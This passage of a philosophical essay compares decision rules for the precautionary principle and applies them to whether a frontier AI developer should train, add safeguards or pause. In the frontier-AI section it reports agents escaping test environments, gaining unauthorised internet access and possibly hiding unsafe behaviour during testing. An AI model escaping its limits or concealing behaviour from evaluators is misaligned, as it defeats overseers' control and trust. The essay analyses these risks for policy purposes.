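Another objection to Gamma-maximin is that people who follow it may abandon a plan for no good reason. Suppose the player in Ellsberg's game learns whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black. If it is yellow, she wins no matter which she would have chosen.

At the start she plans to choose black. That plan wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a known chance of 60 in 90. But if she learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance that it is black could be anything from zero to two-thirds, while the chance that it is red is at least one-third. Under Gamma-maximin she then switches to red, even though she knew from the start that she might learn this, and philosophers call such a switch dynamic inconsistency.

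It can also make her avoid information. If she foresees the change, she knows that hearing the news would in effect leave her with the bet on "red or yellow", which may win only 30 times in 90. Her lowest expected winnings would fall from $60 to $30, so she would pay almost $30 not to hear the news. If a precautionary rule gave governments a reason to pay to avoid information, that would count against the rule.

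The usual reply is that the gambler should choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. An agency can do this more easily than a gambler, because it can publish a rule in advance specifying what it will do after each possible test result. But this works only if the agency can anticipate the results, and later officials may see no reason to follow a plan they would not choose now.

The problem also does not arise with every kind of information. Suppose a free study would show whether *p* is above or below 0.05. If it is below, the government can approve the pesticide with an expected utility of at least 45. Otherwise it can still hold and get 40. Gamma-maximin gives no reason to refuse this study. The problem arises in Ellsberg's game because the unknown numbers of black and yellow balls offset each other in the original bet, and learning that the ball is not yellow removes that offset.

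### Splitting the money

Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* examines how a donor should divide a sum of money among charities. Caution can be a reason to divide it instead of giving everything to the most promising charity. Governments face similar choices when they have several ways to prevent a disaster.

Suppose a town can spend its flood budget on a wall, which prevents 100 units of damage if the next flood comes from the river, or on pumps, which prevent 100 if it comes from the drains. The chance that it comes from the river is between 0.3 and 0.8. Splitting the money prevents 49 units either way. The lowest expected benefit is 30 for the wall, 20 for the pumps and 49 for the split, so the split is the Gamma-maximin choice.

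The two-step rule gives a different answer. Whatever the chance of a river flood, either the wall or the pumps has an expected benefit of at least 50. The split is therefore not the best option under any single probability, so the first step removes it. Gamma-maximin then chooses the wall, although the wall's lowest expected benefit is much worse than the split's.

Now suppose the pumps are unavailable. The split becomes E-admissible, because it is better than the wall if the chance of a river flood is below 0.49. The two-step rule then selects the split. The town would therefore choose the wall only because it could have bought pumps it does not want. This violates a condition Stewart calls Property α, which requires acceptable options to remain acceptable when others are removed.

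A supporter of the two-step rule can reply that an option should be chosen for safety only if it is best on some credible view of the facts. This requirement is sensible when the choice is between approving a pesticide and holding it back. It is much less convincing when the cautious choice is a compromise, since a compromise is often second best whatever the facts are. In such cases, Gamma-maximin alone seems a better model of precaution.

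### Caution when the probability is known

Ambiguity aversion can't explain caution towards a danger whose probability is known. If scientists discovered that *p* was exactly 0.03, Go would have an expected utility of 67, and every rule that uses a range would rank it above Hold.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which holding can still be reasonable. In Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, each person has an attitude to risk as well as probabilities and utilities. A risk function *r* represents this attitude. To evaluate an option, she starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by *r* of the chance of doing at least that well. If the outcomes from worst to best have utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the result is

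*u*₁ + *r*(chance of at least *u*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(chance of *u*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

If *r* leaves every probability unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might instead square the probabilities, which reduces the weight of improvements. The worst outcome of Go is −1,000, and there is a 0.97 chance of doing 1,100 better than that. Its value is

−1,000 + 0.97² × 1,100 ≈ 35,

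which is less than 40, so she holds. Squaring has a simple interpretation, since the result is what she could expect if she had to accept the worse of two independent draws. For her, Go is worth the danger only if *p* is below about 2.8%, compared with 5.5% for someone who maximises expected utility.

Unlike maximin, risk-weighted expected utility takes every outcome into account. In Buchak's example, a job at a new company has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01. Squaring the probabilities of getting at least 4, at least 6 and 7 gives 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1, or about 3.1. The better outcomes still raise the total, so a large enough chance of success could make up for the danger of failure.

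For the same reason, Buchak says the theory satisfies the conditions in Peterson's theorems, provided moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one always improves an option. The theory must therefore violate the sufficient-difference principle in some cases, because a large enough benefit can justify a greater chance of catastrophe.

One possible objection is that cautious officials will get bad results if they judge many risks separately. Suppose that a hundred pesticides each offer the choice between Go and Hold, with *p* known to be 0.03, and that the catastrophes are independent and their losses add up. An official who squares the probabilities holds back each pesticide and gets 4,000 in total. Yet her own method would value approving all hundred as a single option at more than 5,600, because the good and bad results would nearly average out. Judging applications one at a time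 thus leads her to approve too little, whereas it leads a regulator with a de minimis threshold to approve too much.

Buchak argues that people should evaluate whole series of choices, and that attitudes to risk matter most when a choice is not repeated and its outcomes differ greatly. This reasoning works well for pesticides whose effects are local. But it gives officials no reason to be less cautious about a danger that could end the series, because nobody can average out the loss of a whole society.

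### Choosing for people not yet born

Buchak thinks that a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable, so it is unclear which one a government should adopt. She proposes that when we choose for someone whose attitude we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a carpool driver who finds that the seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk.

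To apply this to climate policy, Buchak compares a policy of unlimited emissions with one that limits them. The numbers are only illustrative:

| | Chance of drastic warming | Value for future people if it happens | Value for future people otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited emissions | 5% | −10,000 | 500 |
| Limited emissions | 1% | −10,000 | 0 |

The expected utility is −25 for unlimited emissions and −100 for limited ones, so someone who maximises it would not limit emissions. Buchak tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could care roughly five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but not much more. Raising probabilities to the power of 2.5 represents roughly that attitude. The value of unlimited emissions is then about −764 and that of limited emissions about −248, so limiting emissions is much better. Even a power of 1.2 would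 make limiting emissions the better option.

In the example, drastic warming has a value of only −1,000 for people alive now, and unlimited emissions remain better for them even at a power of 2.5. Buchak argues that future people have more at stake and are at least as numerous, so their interest in the cautious policy prevails.

The argument gives a moral reason for caution that doesn't depend on ignorance of the odds. Its weakest part is the assumption that the most cautious reasonable attitude should be the default. Buchak admits to not knowing why someone who suffers a disaster can complain about our choice while someone who misses a benefit cannot. This asymmetry is plausible for broken seat belts, but less plausible if the cautious policy would leave future people very poor, because they could then complain too. However, poverty would lower the value of the cautious policy, so the calculation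 can account for that complaint.

### Putting catastrophe first

Buchak's theory allows trade-offs between catastrophes and ordinary benefits. Lexical utilities forbid them by ranking options first by their chance of catastrophe. In Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, the model under examination is one that Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed in 2021. Bartha and Steel developed it further in 2023. It uses two utility functions. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, and the second measures ordinary costs and benefits. In symbols, officials should choose *B* over *A* if

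EU₁(*B*) > EU₁(*A*), or EU₁(*B*) = EU₁(*A*) and EU₂(*B*) > EU₂(*A*).

EU₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe, so other benefits only break ties. In the pesticide example, officials hold whenever *p* is above zero, even if the benefit of Go is a million instead of 100. The model keeps all the standard axioms of expected utility except continuity, which requires some trade-off to be acceptable. This avoids the theorems without giving up transitivity. Stewart points out that the model reverses the order of the two-step rule, which compares costs and benefits first and applies caution afterwards.

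Such a rule can divide resources among several dangers, although critics complain that it can't. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the rule is to minimise the expected number of them. Suppose that a city has $4 million. The first million spent on its dam cuts the chance of a flood by three percentage points, and the second cuts it by one. The first million spent on vaccines cuts the chance of an epidemic by two points. Further spending on either has no effect. The city should spend two million on the dam and one on vaccines, and it can spend the last million on parks. Giving priority to catastrophes therefore doesn't always use up the whole budget. But if a third million spent on the dam would cut the chance of a flood by even one in a billion, the city would have to take that money from the parks.

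Tiny risks can dominate decisions in the same way. Before physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some critics claimed that it might create a black hole that would destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger. Stefánsson agrees that the experiment was justified, but doubts that anyone could have been absolutely certain it was safe. Under lexical utilities, CERN would have had to abandon the experiment if it added any chance of extinction, whatever its benefits.

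Bartha and Steel could reply that every practical model leaves out some very unlikely events. That amounts to a de minimis threshold, and Stefánsson argues that any such threshold leads to a trilemma. If the threshold is precise, one more professor joining the critics could move the estimated chance from just below it to just above it, and this trivial change would make the experiment unacceptable at any benefit. If the threshold is vague, a series of small increases in danger might lead officials to choose in a circle, as with the farmers' chemical. They could avoid this by ruling out both options wherever the comparison was unclear, but then they would be paralysed.

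The definition of a catastrophe raises the same problem. Imagine that a government counts 5,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its experts agree that there would be at most 4,999 without a lockdown, and it decides against one for the economic benefit. Then an unreliable expert predicts 5,000. If there is any chance that he is right, no economic benefit can now justify avoiding a lockdown. Even if the country has only 4,999 intensive care beds, one patient goes without a bed, which is tragic but hardly enough to justify such a change.

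Bartha and his colleagues defend the model partly on practical grounds. When officials can't estimate probabilities and utilities precisely, an approximation that gives priority to avoiding catastrophe may produce better decisions than an elaborate calculation with invented numbers. Stefánsson accepts that this may be true in many important cases. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that a sharp line makes sense for human extinction, because near-extinction may differ in kind from extinction. That would remove the problem of the vague number of patients, but not the problem of tiny probabilities.

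Officials could avoid the trilemma by giving catastrophe a very large but finite penalty. Small changes in danger would then have small effects. But a large enough benefit could again outweigh the danger, and the model would be a form of expected utility theory. Its supporters have to decide whether they want avoiding catastrophe to take strict priority or only to carry a large finite penalty. Strict priority is defensible as a rule of thumb for a few extreme dangers, but not as an account of how much every small risk matters.

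Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) generalise the model to include ethical catastrophes, so a precaution can itself count as a catastrophe. Their example is the exclusion of men who have sex with men from donating blood, which officials have justified by the higher rate of HIV in this group. If such discrimination can be catastrophic, the rule no longer automatically favours the medically safest policy.

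### Regret and the dying lake

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. It selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. In Hansson's example of the dying lake, minimax regret favours adding iron acetate, whereas maximin favours doing nothing.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke defended minimax regret in 1993 because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo. They showed that it recommends precautions of uncertain effectiveness if the damage without them would be large enough. They also favoured measures with a second purpose, such as a climate policy that reduces local pollution, because these cause less regret if the climate danger turns out to be small. Hansson replied that taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcomes. Adding iron acetate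 could leave the lake dead and the animals' water contaminated, so he thought maximin captured precaution better.

Hansson is right about the ordinary meaning of "precaution", but Chisholm and Clarke have the better argument about policy, because maximin does not account for the benefits people give up.

The main drawback of minimax regret is that an option nobody wants can change the answer. Suppose that the officials could also dredge the lake. This does 8 units of harm and saves the lake only in the state where iron acetate would not help. The regrets are then:

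| | Only iron acetate saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | Only dredging saves the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Dredge the lake | 15 | 8 | 0 |

Without dredging, the regrets in the last column were 5 for iron acetate and 0 for doing nothing, so iron acetate had the smaller maximum. With dredging, its maximum is 9, and doing nothing has the smallest, at 7. The officials would switch from adding iron acetate to doing nothing because of an option they reject.

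A defender of the rule can say that the regret is real, because the officials would now know they could have saved the lake by dredging it. This explains the switch but leaves the rule easy to manipulate. A company that wanted the officials to do nothing would only have to add a suitable alternative to the list. The officials should therefore settle the list before anyone calculates the regrets.

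### Good enough across the range

Under robust satisficing, officials set a standard for what is good enough and choose the option that meets it across the widest range of plausible probabilities, instead of looking for the best option. Jan Sprenger argued in 2012 that robustness is essential for precaution. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examined robust satisficing for long-term policy in 2022, and Stewart cites their paper for the objection that E-admissibility is too permissive.

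Suppose the government considers a pesticide policy good enough if its expected utility is at least zero. Hold meets this standard for every *p* from 0.01 to 0.10, but Go fails if *p* is above about 0.09, so the government chooses Hold. If the standard is 45 instead, Hold never meets it, but Go does when *p* is 0.05 or less, so the government approves the pesticide.

Unless a legislature sets the standard first, an official could therefore choose one that gives the answer she wants, as she could with Steel's safety target. The rule may also permit a poor choice. If *p* is at most 0.05 and the standard is zero, both options meet it at every admissible probability, so the rule permits Hold even though Go always has a higher expected utility. Officials then need some other way to compare the remaining options, perhaps by cost.

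### When holding back is dangerous too

Hold has been safe so far, but Sunstein's objection concerns cases in which the precaution may itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose that without the pesticide there is a chance *q* of a famine, which also counts as −1,000. The strong precautionary principle then forbids both options, while the formal rules compare them.

If *p* is between 0.01 and 0.10 and *q* is between 0.02 and 0.04, the lowest expected utilities are −10 for Go and −1.6 for Hold, so Gamma-maximin still favours Hold. If *q* could be as high as 0.05, the lowest expected utility for Hold falls to −12, and the rule favours Go. A government that followed the rule would therefore have to study the dangers of its precautions as carefully as those of the pesticide.

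Now suppose that *p* is exactly 0.03 and *q* is exactly 0.02. Someone who squares the probabilities values Go at about 35 and Hold at about −1, so she approves the pesticide. Hold ranks higher under lexical utilities, because *q* is lower than *p*. If *p* and *q* are instead overlapping ranges, the lexical rule as stated can't rank the two options, although Bartha and DesRoches also describe a version that works without numerical probabilities.

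Almost all of these rules answer the charge of incoherence, since they compare options and always leave at least one available. The exception is a lexical rule with a vague threshold, which may permit circular choices or leave no permitted option. They need different information:

| Rule | Probabilities | Values and other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin, E-admissibility or both | A set of admissible probabilities | Numerical utilities |
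| Weighted mix | A set of admissible probabilities | Numerical utilities and a weight for the worst case |
| Risk avoidance | An exact probability for each outcome | Numerical utilities and a risk function |
| Lexical utilities | The chance of catastrophe under each option | A definition of catastrophe, and numerical utilities to break ties |
| Minimax regret | None | Numerical utilities and a fixed list of options |
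| Robust satisficing | A set of admissible probabilities | Numerical utilities and a standard for what is good enough |

Every rule in the table requires a value judgment that scientists can't supply. A factory inspector in 1912 would have found the probabilities easier to judge than the values. If a fan cost 1 and the illness it might prevent counted as 1,000, Gamma-maximin would have favoured the fan as long as the highest credible chance that it would prevent the illness was above one in a thousand. The reports of deaths from asbestos would have been enough to support a chance that high.

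## What each version says about developing frontier AI

Ventilation in an asbestos factory endangered nobody, so an inspector in 1912 could have required it without much thought about side effects. A company deciding whether to build a more powerful AI system has no equally harmless precaution. If it stops development, a less careful rival may overtake it, and people may wait longer for medicines that AI could help discover.

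Frontier AI consists of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies train on thousands of specialised chips. Suppose that one of these developers is ready to begin its next large training run. It could:

- proceed as planned;
- proceed under added safeguards and outside review;
- pause alone;
- pause jointly with its rivals.

The developer can't bring about a joint pause by itself, because that takes an agreement or a law.

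### The evidence of danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated how much harm 24 kinds of risk might do by 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, they put the chance at 21.5%, or 12% if companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

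"Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. If a life is worth $6.1 million, as in the arsenic rule, $100 billion equals about 16,000 deaths. An expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack could therefore have given a high figure without expecting mass death. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

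Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. According to Saeri and colleagues, tournament estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, but one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. Part of the gap therefore comes from differing definitions, though nobody knows how much.

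The survey and the 2022 tournament came before a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments. In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These incidents show that agents sometimes get past the limits their developers set, which is one step in the most common account of how a catastrophe might happen, although they don't show that one will follow. There is no such evidence for the story in which a solvent ban ends in world war.

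The danger therefore meets a knowledge condition that requires a plausible mechanism and some supporting observations. Whether it meets a minimum probability of 1% by 2030 depends on whether officials trust the survey or the tournaments. Both estimate the danger from AI development as a whole, and a single training run accounts for only part of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the accumulation of risk across developers as an unsolved problem. If each developer considers only the danger its model adds to that of existing models, every run may look acceptable while the total keeps rising, as with the hundred permits.

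### What a pause might cost

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes what could happen if governments make the wrong decision about a proposed treaty to halt frontier AI. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to human extinction. Governments that wrongly sign risk losing economic, scientific and medical benefits, and falling behind any country that stays out or cheats.

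In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He sells AI, so his claim deserves some caution. But about 60 million people die every year, and if a pause delayed treatments that would prevent only 1% of those deaths, about 600,000 more people would die for each year of delay. That is more than the deaths Gee and Greenberg cite from asbestos in the European Union over several decades.

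The other danger is that a rival takes the lead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner gains nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt all the competitors equally. A simplified version with two developers shows how the argument works. Suppose that success is worth 100 to whoever goes first, that going first costs 10, and that there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe whichever developer does it:

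| | Catastrophe costs each developer 1,000 | Catastrophe costs each developer 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Go first | −130 | −1,930 |
| Wait while the rival goes first | −200 | −2,000 |
| Advantage of going first | 70 | 70 |

Going first has a negative expected payoff, whereas both developers would get zero if neither went. But each does better by going than by letting the other go. Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change this, because the expected harm is the same whichever developer goes. Tan concludes that neither a greater danger nor smaller disasters along the way will slow such a race.

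The conclusion depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the danger. If the waiting developer did safety research and shared it with the rival, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, waiting would be worth −100 and going first −130. The size of the catastrophe would then matter a great deal. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way.

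Tan proposes changing the payoffs. In the example, going first would have no advantage if the winner had to give the loser about 44% of the prize. Tan would also make developers liable for unsafe deployment. He argues that the prospect of liability would deter them, even though nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

### The weak and strong versions

The weak version rules out arguing that development should proceed because nobody has proved the next model dangerous. Prominent opponents of a pause mostly make other arguments. Amodei, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because powerful AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. He could accept the weak version and still oppose a pause.

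Steel's meta-principle rules out slightly more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also lists as unsolved how to define acceptable risk for frontier AI and how to make trade-offs when many effects are hard to quantify. Under the meta-principle, a government must not put off every measure until researchers have solved these problems.

The strong version forbids the training run, with or without safeguards, because serious harm is possible either way. It also forbids a unilateral pause, which might let a less careful rival take the lead, and a joint pause, which might delay life-saving medicines. Sunstein's objection therefore applies in full. Terje Aven's less extreme formulation, which Stefánsson quotes, requires people to take precautions or forgo an activity when its consequences could be serious and the science is uncertain. A developer could comply by proceeding with safeguards,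 but the wording doesn't specify how strong those safeguards must be.

### How long one developer can pause

Steel's procedure starts with a safety target. Suppose the target is to prevent any event in which AI kills more than a million people, and the knowledge condition requires a plausible mechanism with some supporting observations. The training run meets this condition, so the developer has to look for a remedy.

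A long pause by one developer alone is inconsistent. If rivals use similar methods, the evidence against the developer's training run counts equally against the run that a rival will carry out a few months later. On that evidence, the pause would not prevent the harm, just as a ban on one solvent did not when factories would switch to another that also caused tumours. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who favour a worldwide halt, estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

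One could object that the rival would have trained its model anyway, so the pause doesn't cause that danger. This is fair if the rival is equally careful, in which case the pause does little harm but also little good. If the rival is less careful and the pause lets it take the lead, the pause adds a danger of its own.

A short pause is different, because a developer with a six-month lead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run, the main stage of training, by at least six weeks. In remarks quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and to protect the model from theft. He added that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart,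 and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay is therefore more like an added safeguard than a halt, and it can pass Steel's test.

Such a pause may be too short to make AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, a developer that paused alone for long enough to make AI safe would lose its lead.

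A developer might have a reason to stop that this test leaves out. Stephen John's view that it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it fits a company better than a government. Someone who thinks her own training run might kill millions may refuse to carry it out, whatever her rivals do. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That could be a good reason for a company to stop, but stopping would not protect the public from anyone else's model.

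### Joint pauses and safety cases

A joint pause removes the problem of the rival if every important developer takes part. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require authorities to approve and monitor runs above 10^22. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover new models well below the frontier. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The halt might last decades, but people could keep using existing AI systems.

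Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify such an agreement because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said the world lacks the tools to slow development deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. One expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a joint slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

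Even an agreement that everyone kept could fail the consistency test. If each year of delay caused 600,000 deaths, a two-year pause would exceed the limit of a million. The evidence for those deaths is speculative, but so is much of the evidence for an AI catastrophe. A target that covers only events killing hundreds of millions of people would avoid this conflict for pauses shorter than a century or so. But the tournaments' estimates for events that large are very low, so officials would need to accept weaker evidence. Scher and colleagues also admit that their agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think it would create fewer than the present course.

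A less burdensome remedy is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that the burden of proof for AI safety should be precautionary, and that the evidence should be stronger when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. Navaie cites aircraft designers' target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but only as an analogy, because nobody has the accident statistics to set such a figure for AI.

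He also explains that a safety case can't give certainty because people can use a general-purpose model in countless ways, which no finite set of tests can cover, and because a model might hide unsafe behaviour during testing. Outside checks are rare too. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI safety and alignment, Navaie found none that cited independent verification of its main claim.

No developer could comply with a law that required proof that a catastrophe was impossible, so the law would in effect halt development. A lower standard could pass Steel's consistency test if it applied to all developers, since a careful company would then lose nothing to a careless one. But the standard would also have to reduce the risk enough. The experts in the Delphi survey still gave dangerous capabilities a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe if people took pragmatic precautions. A government that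 wanted to keep that chance below 1% would need much stronger safeguards or a joint pause.

### Which worst case is worse

Two of Gardiner's conditions for using maximin are fairly easy to meet here. The disagreement between the survey and the tournaments suggests that the probabilities are unreliable, and the incidents of 2026 make loss of control more realistic. Another condition, that people care little about the gains they would give up, is harder to meet. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, people would keep the AI systems they already have, but a patient whose disease those systems can't help to cure has good reason to want better ones.

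On Aldred's reading, the patient's interest in a cure doesn't defeat the maximin argument, because no cure could make up for human extinction. But the option maximin favours must guarantee that people avoid extinction. A lone pause clearly can't do this, and a joint pause can do it only if nobody cheats.

Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle applies only if nobody can assign probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which discusses his work on Knightian uncertainty, argues that with frontier AI people can't even conceive of all the relevant events. That would satisfy Sunstein's condition, but it also means that officials can't be sure they have found each option's worst case. Among the cases people have thought of, the worst might be:

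| Option | Possible worst cases |
|---|---|
| Proceed | The developer's own model causes human extinction |
| Proceed with safeguards | The safeguards fail, and the model causes extinction |
| Pause alone | A rival's model causes extinction, or the rival uses AI to set up a permanent dictatorship |
| Pause jointly | A secret project causes extinction or sets up a permanent dictatorship |

If officials take all these cases seriously, every option could end in extinction, so maximin doesn't settle the choice unless dictatorship would be even worse. Officials can get an answer by ruling some cases out. For example, if they think inspectors would find any secret project, the worst result of a joint pause is losing AI's benefits, and maximin favours the pause.

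Now suppose that no agreement is possible, and a rival's model would not kill anyone but would give the rival permanent power. Maximin then favours pausing alone if extinction is worse than permanent dictatorship, and proceeding if dictatorship is worse. Further research on AI can't settle which is worse. Maximin also gives no weight to the chance that AI will cure most diseases, the kind of "miracle" that Sunstein worried a regulator would overlook.

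### Using the estimates

Gamma-maximin takes account of both the benefits and the range of estimates. In the following example, a catastrophe counts as −1,000. The highest chances for the two kinds of training run are close to the survey's figures for dangerous capabilities with and without pragmatic precautions, and the other numbers are invented:

| Option | Value without a catastrophe | Highest credible chance of catastrophe | Lowest expected utility |
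|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 20% | −120 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 95 | 12% | −36 |
| Pause alone | 90 | 20% | −128 |
| Pause jointly | 40 | 3% | 9 |

The rule ranks a joint pause first and training with safeguards second. A lone pause ranks last because the world faces the same danger and gets slightly less benefit. If better safeguards reduced the highest credible chance from 12% to below about 8%, training with safeguards would rank above the joint pause.

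If the highest chance were 0.35% for every option, the rule would favour proceeding as planned. But that result depends on treating a catastrophe as only ten times as bad as the benefits are good. Suppose instead that a catastrophe counts as −100,000, that its chance is 0.35% for proceeding, and that the chances for the other options are lower in the same proportions as in the table. The joint pause is then best again. Someone who accepts the forecasters' low estimates can therefore still support a pause if she thinks extinction is bad enough and that a pause would make it less likely.

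In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the danger from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and rejects the picture of a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. His view is compatible with Gamma-maximin, which allows each way of building AI to have its own range of probabilities of disaster. The disagreement is about how far careful work would lower the upper end of that range. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

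Lexical utilities rank options first by their chance of catastrophe, so they favour the joint pause on the figures in the table. They would also rule out ending the pause to get new medicines if resuming development raised that chance at all.

The same rule may require a developer that can't arrange a joint pause to keep training. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12% if a careful developer leads and 15% if a rival does. The careful developer must then stay ahead, however little it values the profits. But its new models may push its rivals to hurry. If that raised the chance of catastrophe under its leadership to 16%, it would have to pause. The verdict depends on a difference of a few percentage points, which nobody knows how to measure.

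### Whether anyone needs the larger model

The first step in an alternatives assessment is to ask what the training run is for. If the developer says it wants to stay ahead of its rivals, only a more capable model will do, just as only a road will do for an agency that wants to carry more cars. If the purpose is to find new medicines, existing models, or a smaller one trained mainly on biology, might be enough.

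A smaller model could still be a regrettable substitute. One that is good at designing medicines might also help someone design a pathogen. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, mentions the worry that people can download and customise some smaller models until few safeguards remain. Officials would have to assess these dangers by the same standard they apply to the larger model's.

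This method gives a fairly definite answer for many ordinary uses, such as summarising documents, because they don't require a new frontier model. It is less useful if the developer needs a better model to defend against a rival's. Any alternative then has to deal with the rival too, which leads back to a joint pause.

### The verdicts compared

| Version | What it needs | Verdict on the training run | What would reverse it |
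|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The reason someone gives for not acting | No verdict, except that uncertainty is no excuse | Nothing, since it chooses no option |
| Strong | Whether each option might cause serious harm | Forbids every option | Proof that one option is harmless |
| Steel's | A safety target, and evidence about the run and its remedies | Don't proceed without a remedy: a binding safety case if it is sufficient, otherwise a joint pause | Equally good evidence that the remedy would miss the target |
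| Gardiner's | Whether his conditions hold | Joint pause, if it guarantees safety and people can do without better AI | Large benefits that people care about, or a serious chance of cheating |
| Sunstein's | Unknown probabilities, and each option's worst case | Joint pause, if inspectors would catch any cheating | Usable probabilities, or a worse worst case under the pause |
| Gamma-maximin | Values, and a range of probabilities for each option | Joint pause; safeguards if that is unavailable | Better safeguards, or much lower estimates of the danger |
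| Lexical | Which option has the lowest chance of catastrophe | Joint pause; for a lone developer, it depends on the rivals | Evidence that pausing raises the chance |
| Alternatives assessment | The purpose of the run, and other ways to serve it | Use existing or smaller models where they are good enough | A purpose that only the larger model can serve |

The verdicts for Gamma-maximin and the lexical rule use the illustrative figures. Even so, no version in the table clearly recommends a long lone pause, and several favour a joint one. The main disagreement is about whether a joint pause is feasible and how much people would lose by it. Better evidence about AI's dangers and about whether inspectors can find hidden chips would help.

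### Proposals since October 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the incident in September and resumed on 1 October. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports the company saying that the pause hurt its competitive position. The pause counts a little against Tan's claim that smaller disasters won't slow the race, but a few weeks is too short to refute it. According to The Straits Times, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

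Anthropic's delay is also hard for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one. This matters less for a short pause by one developer than for a joint pause, where each developer needs to know that the others have stopped. The post also describes an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. Such a pledge keeps the company from falling behind, but a single unwilling rival can cancel it.

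Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail the law Amodei now wants, which would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model, and regulators could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, though it could use the model for safety work immediately. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

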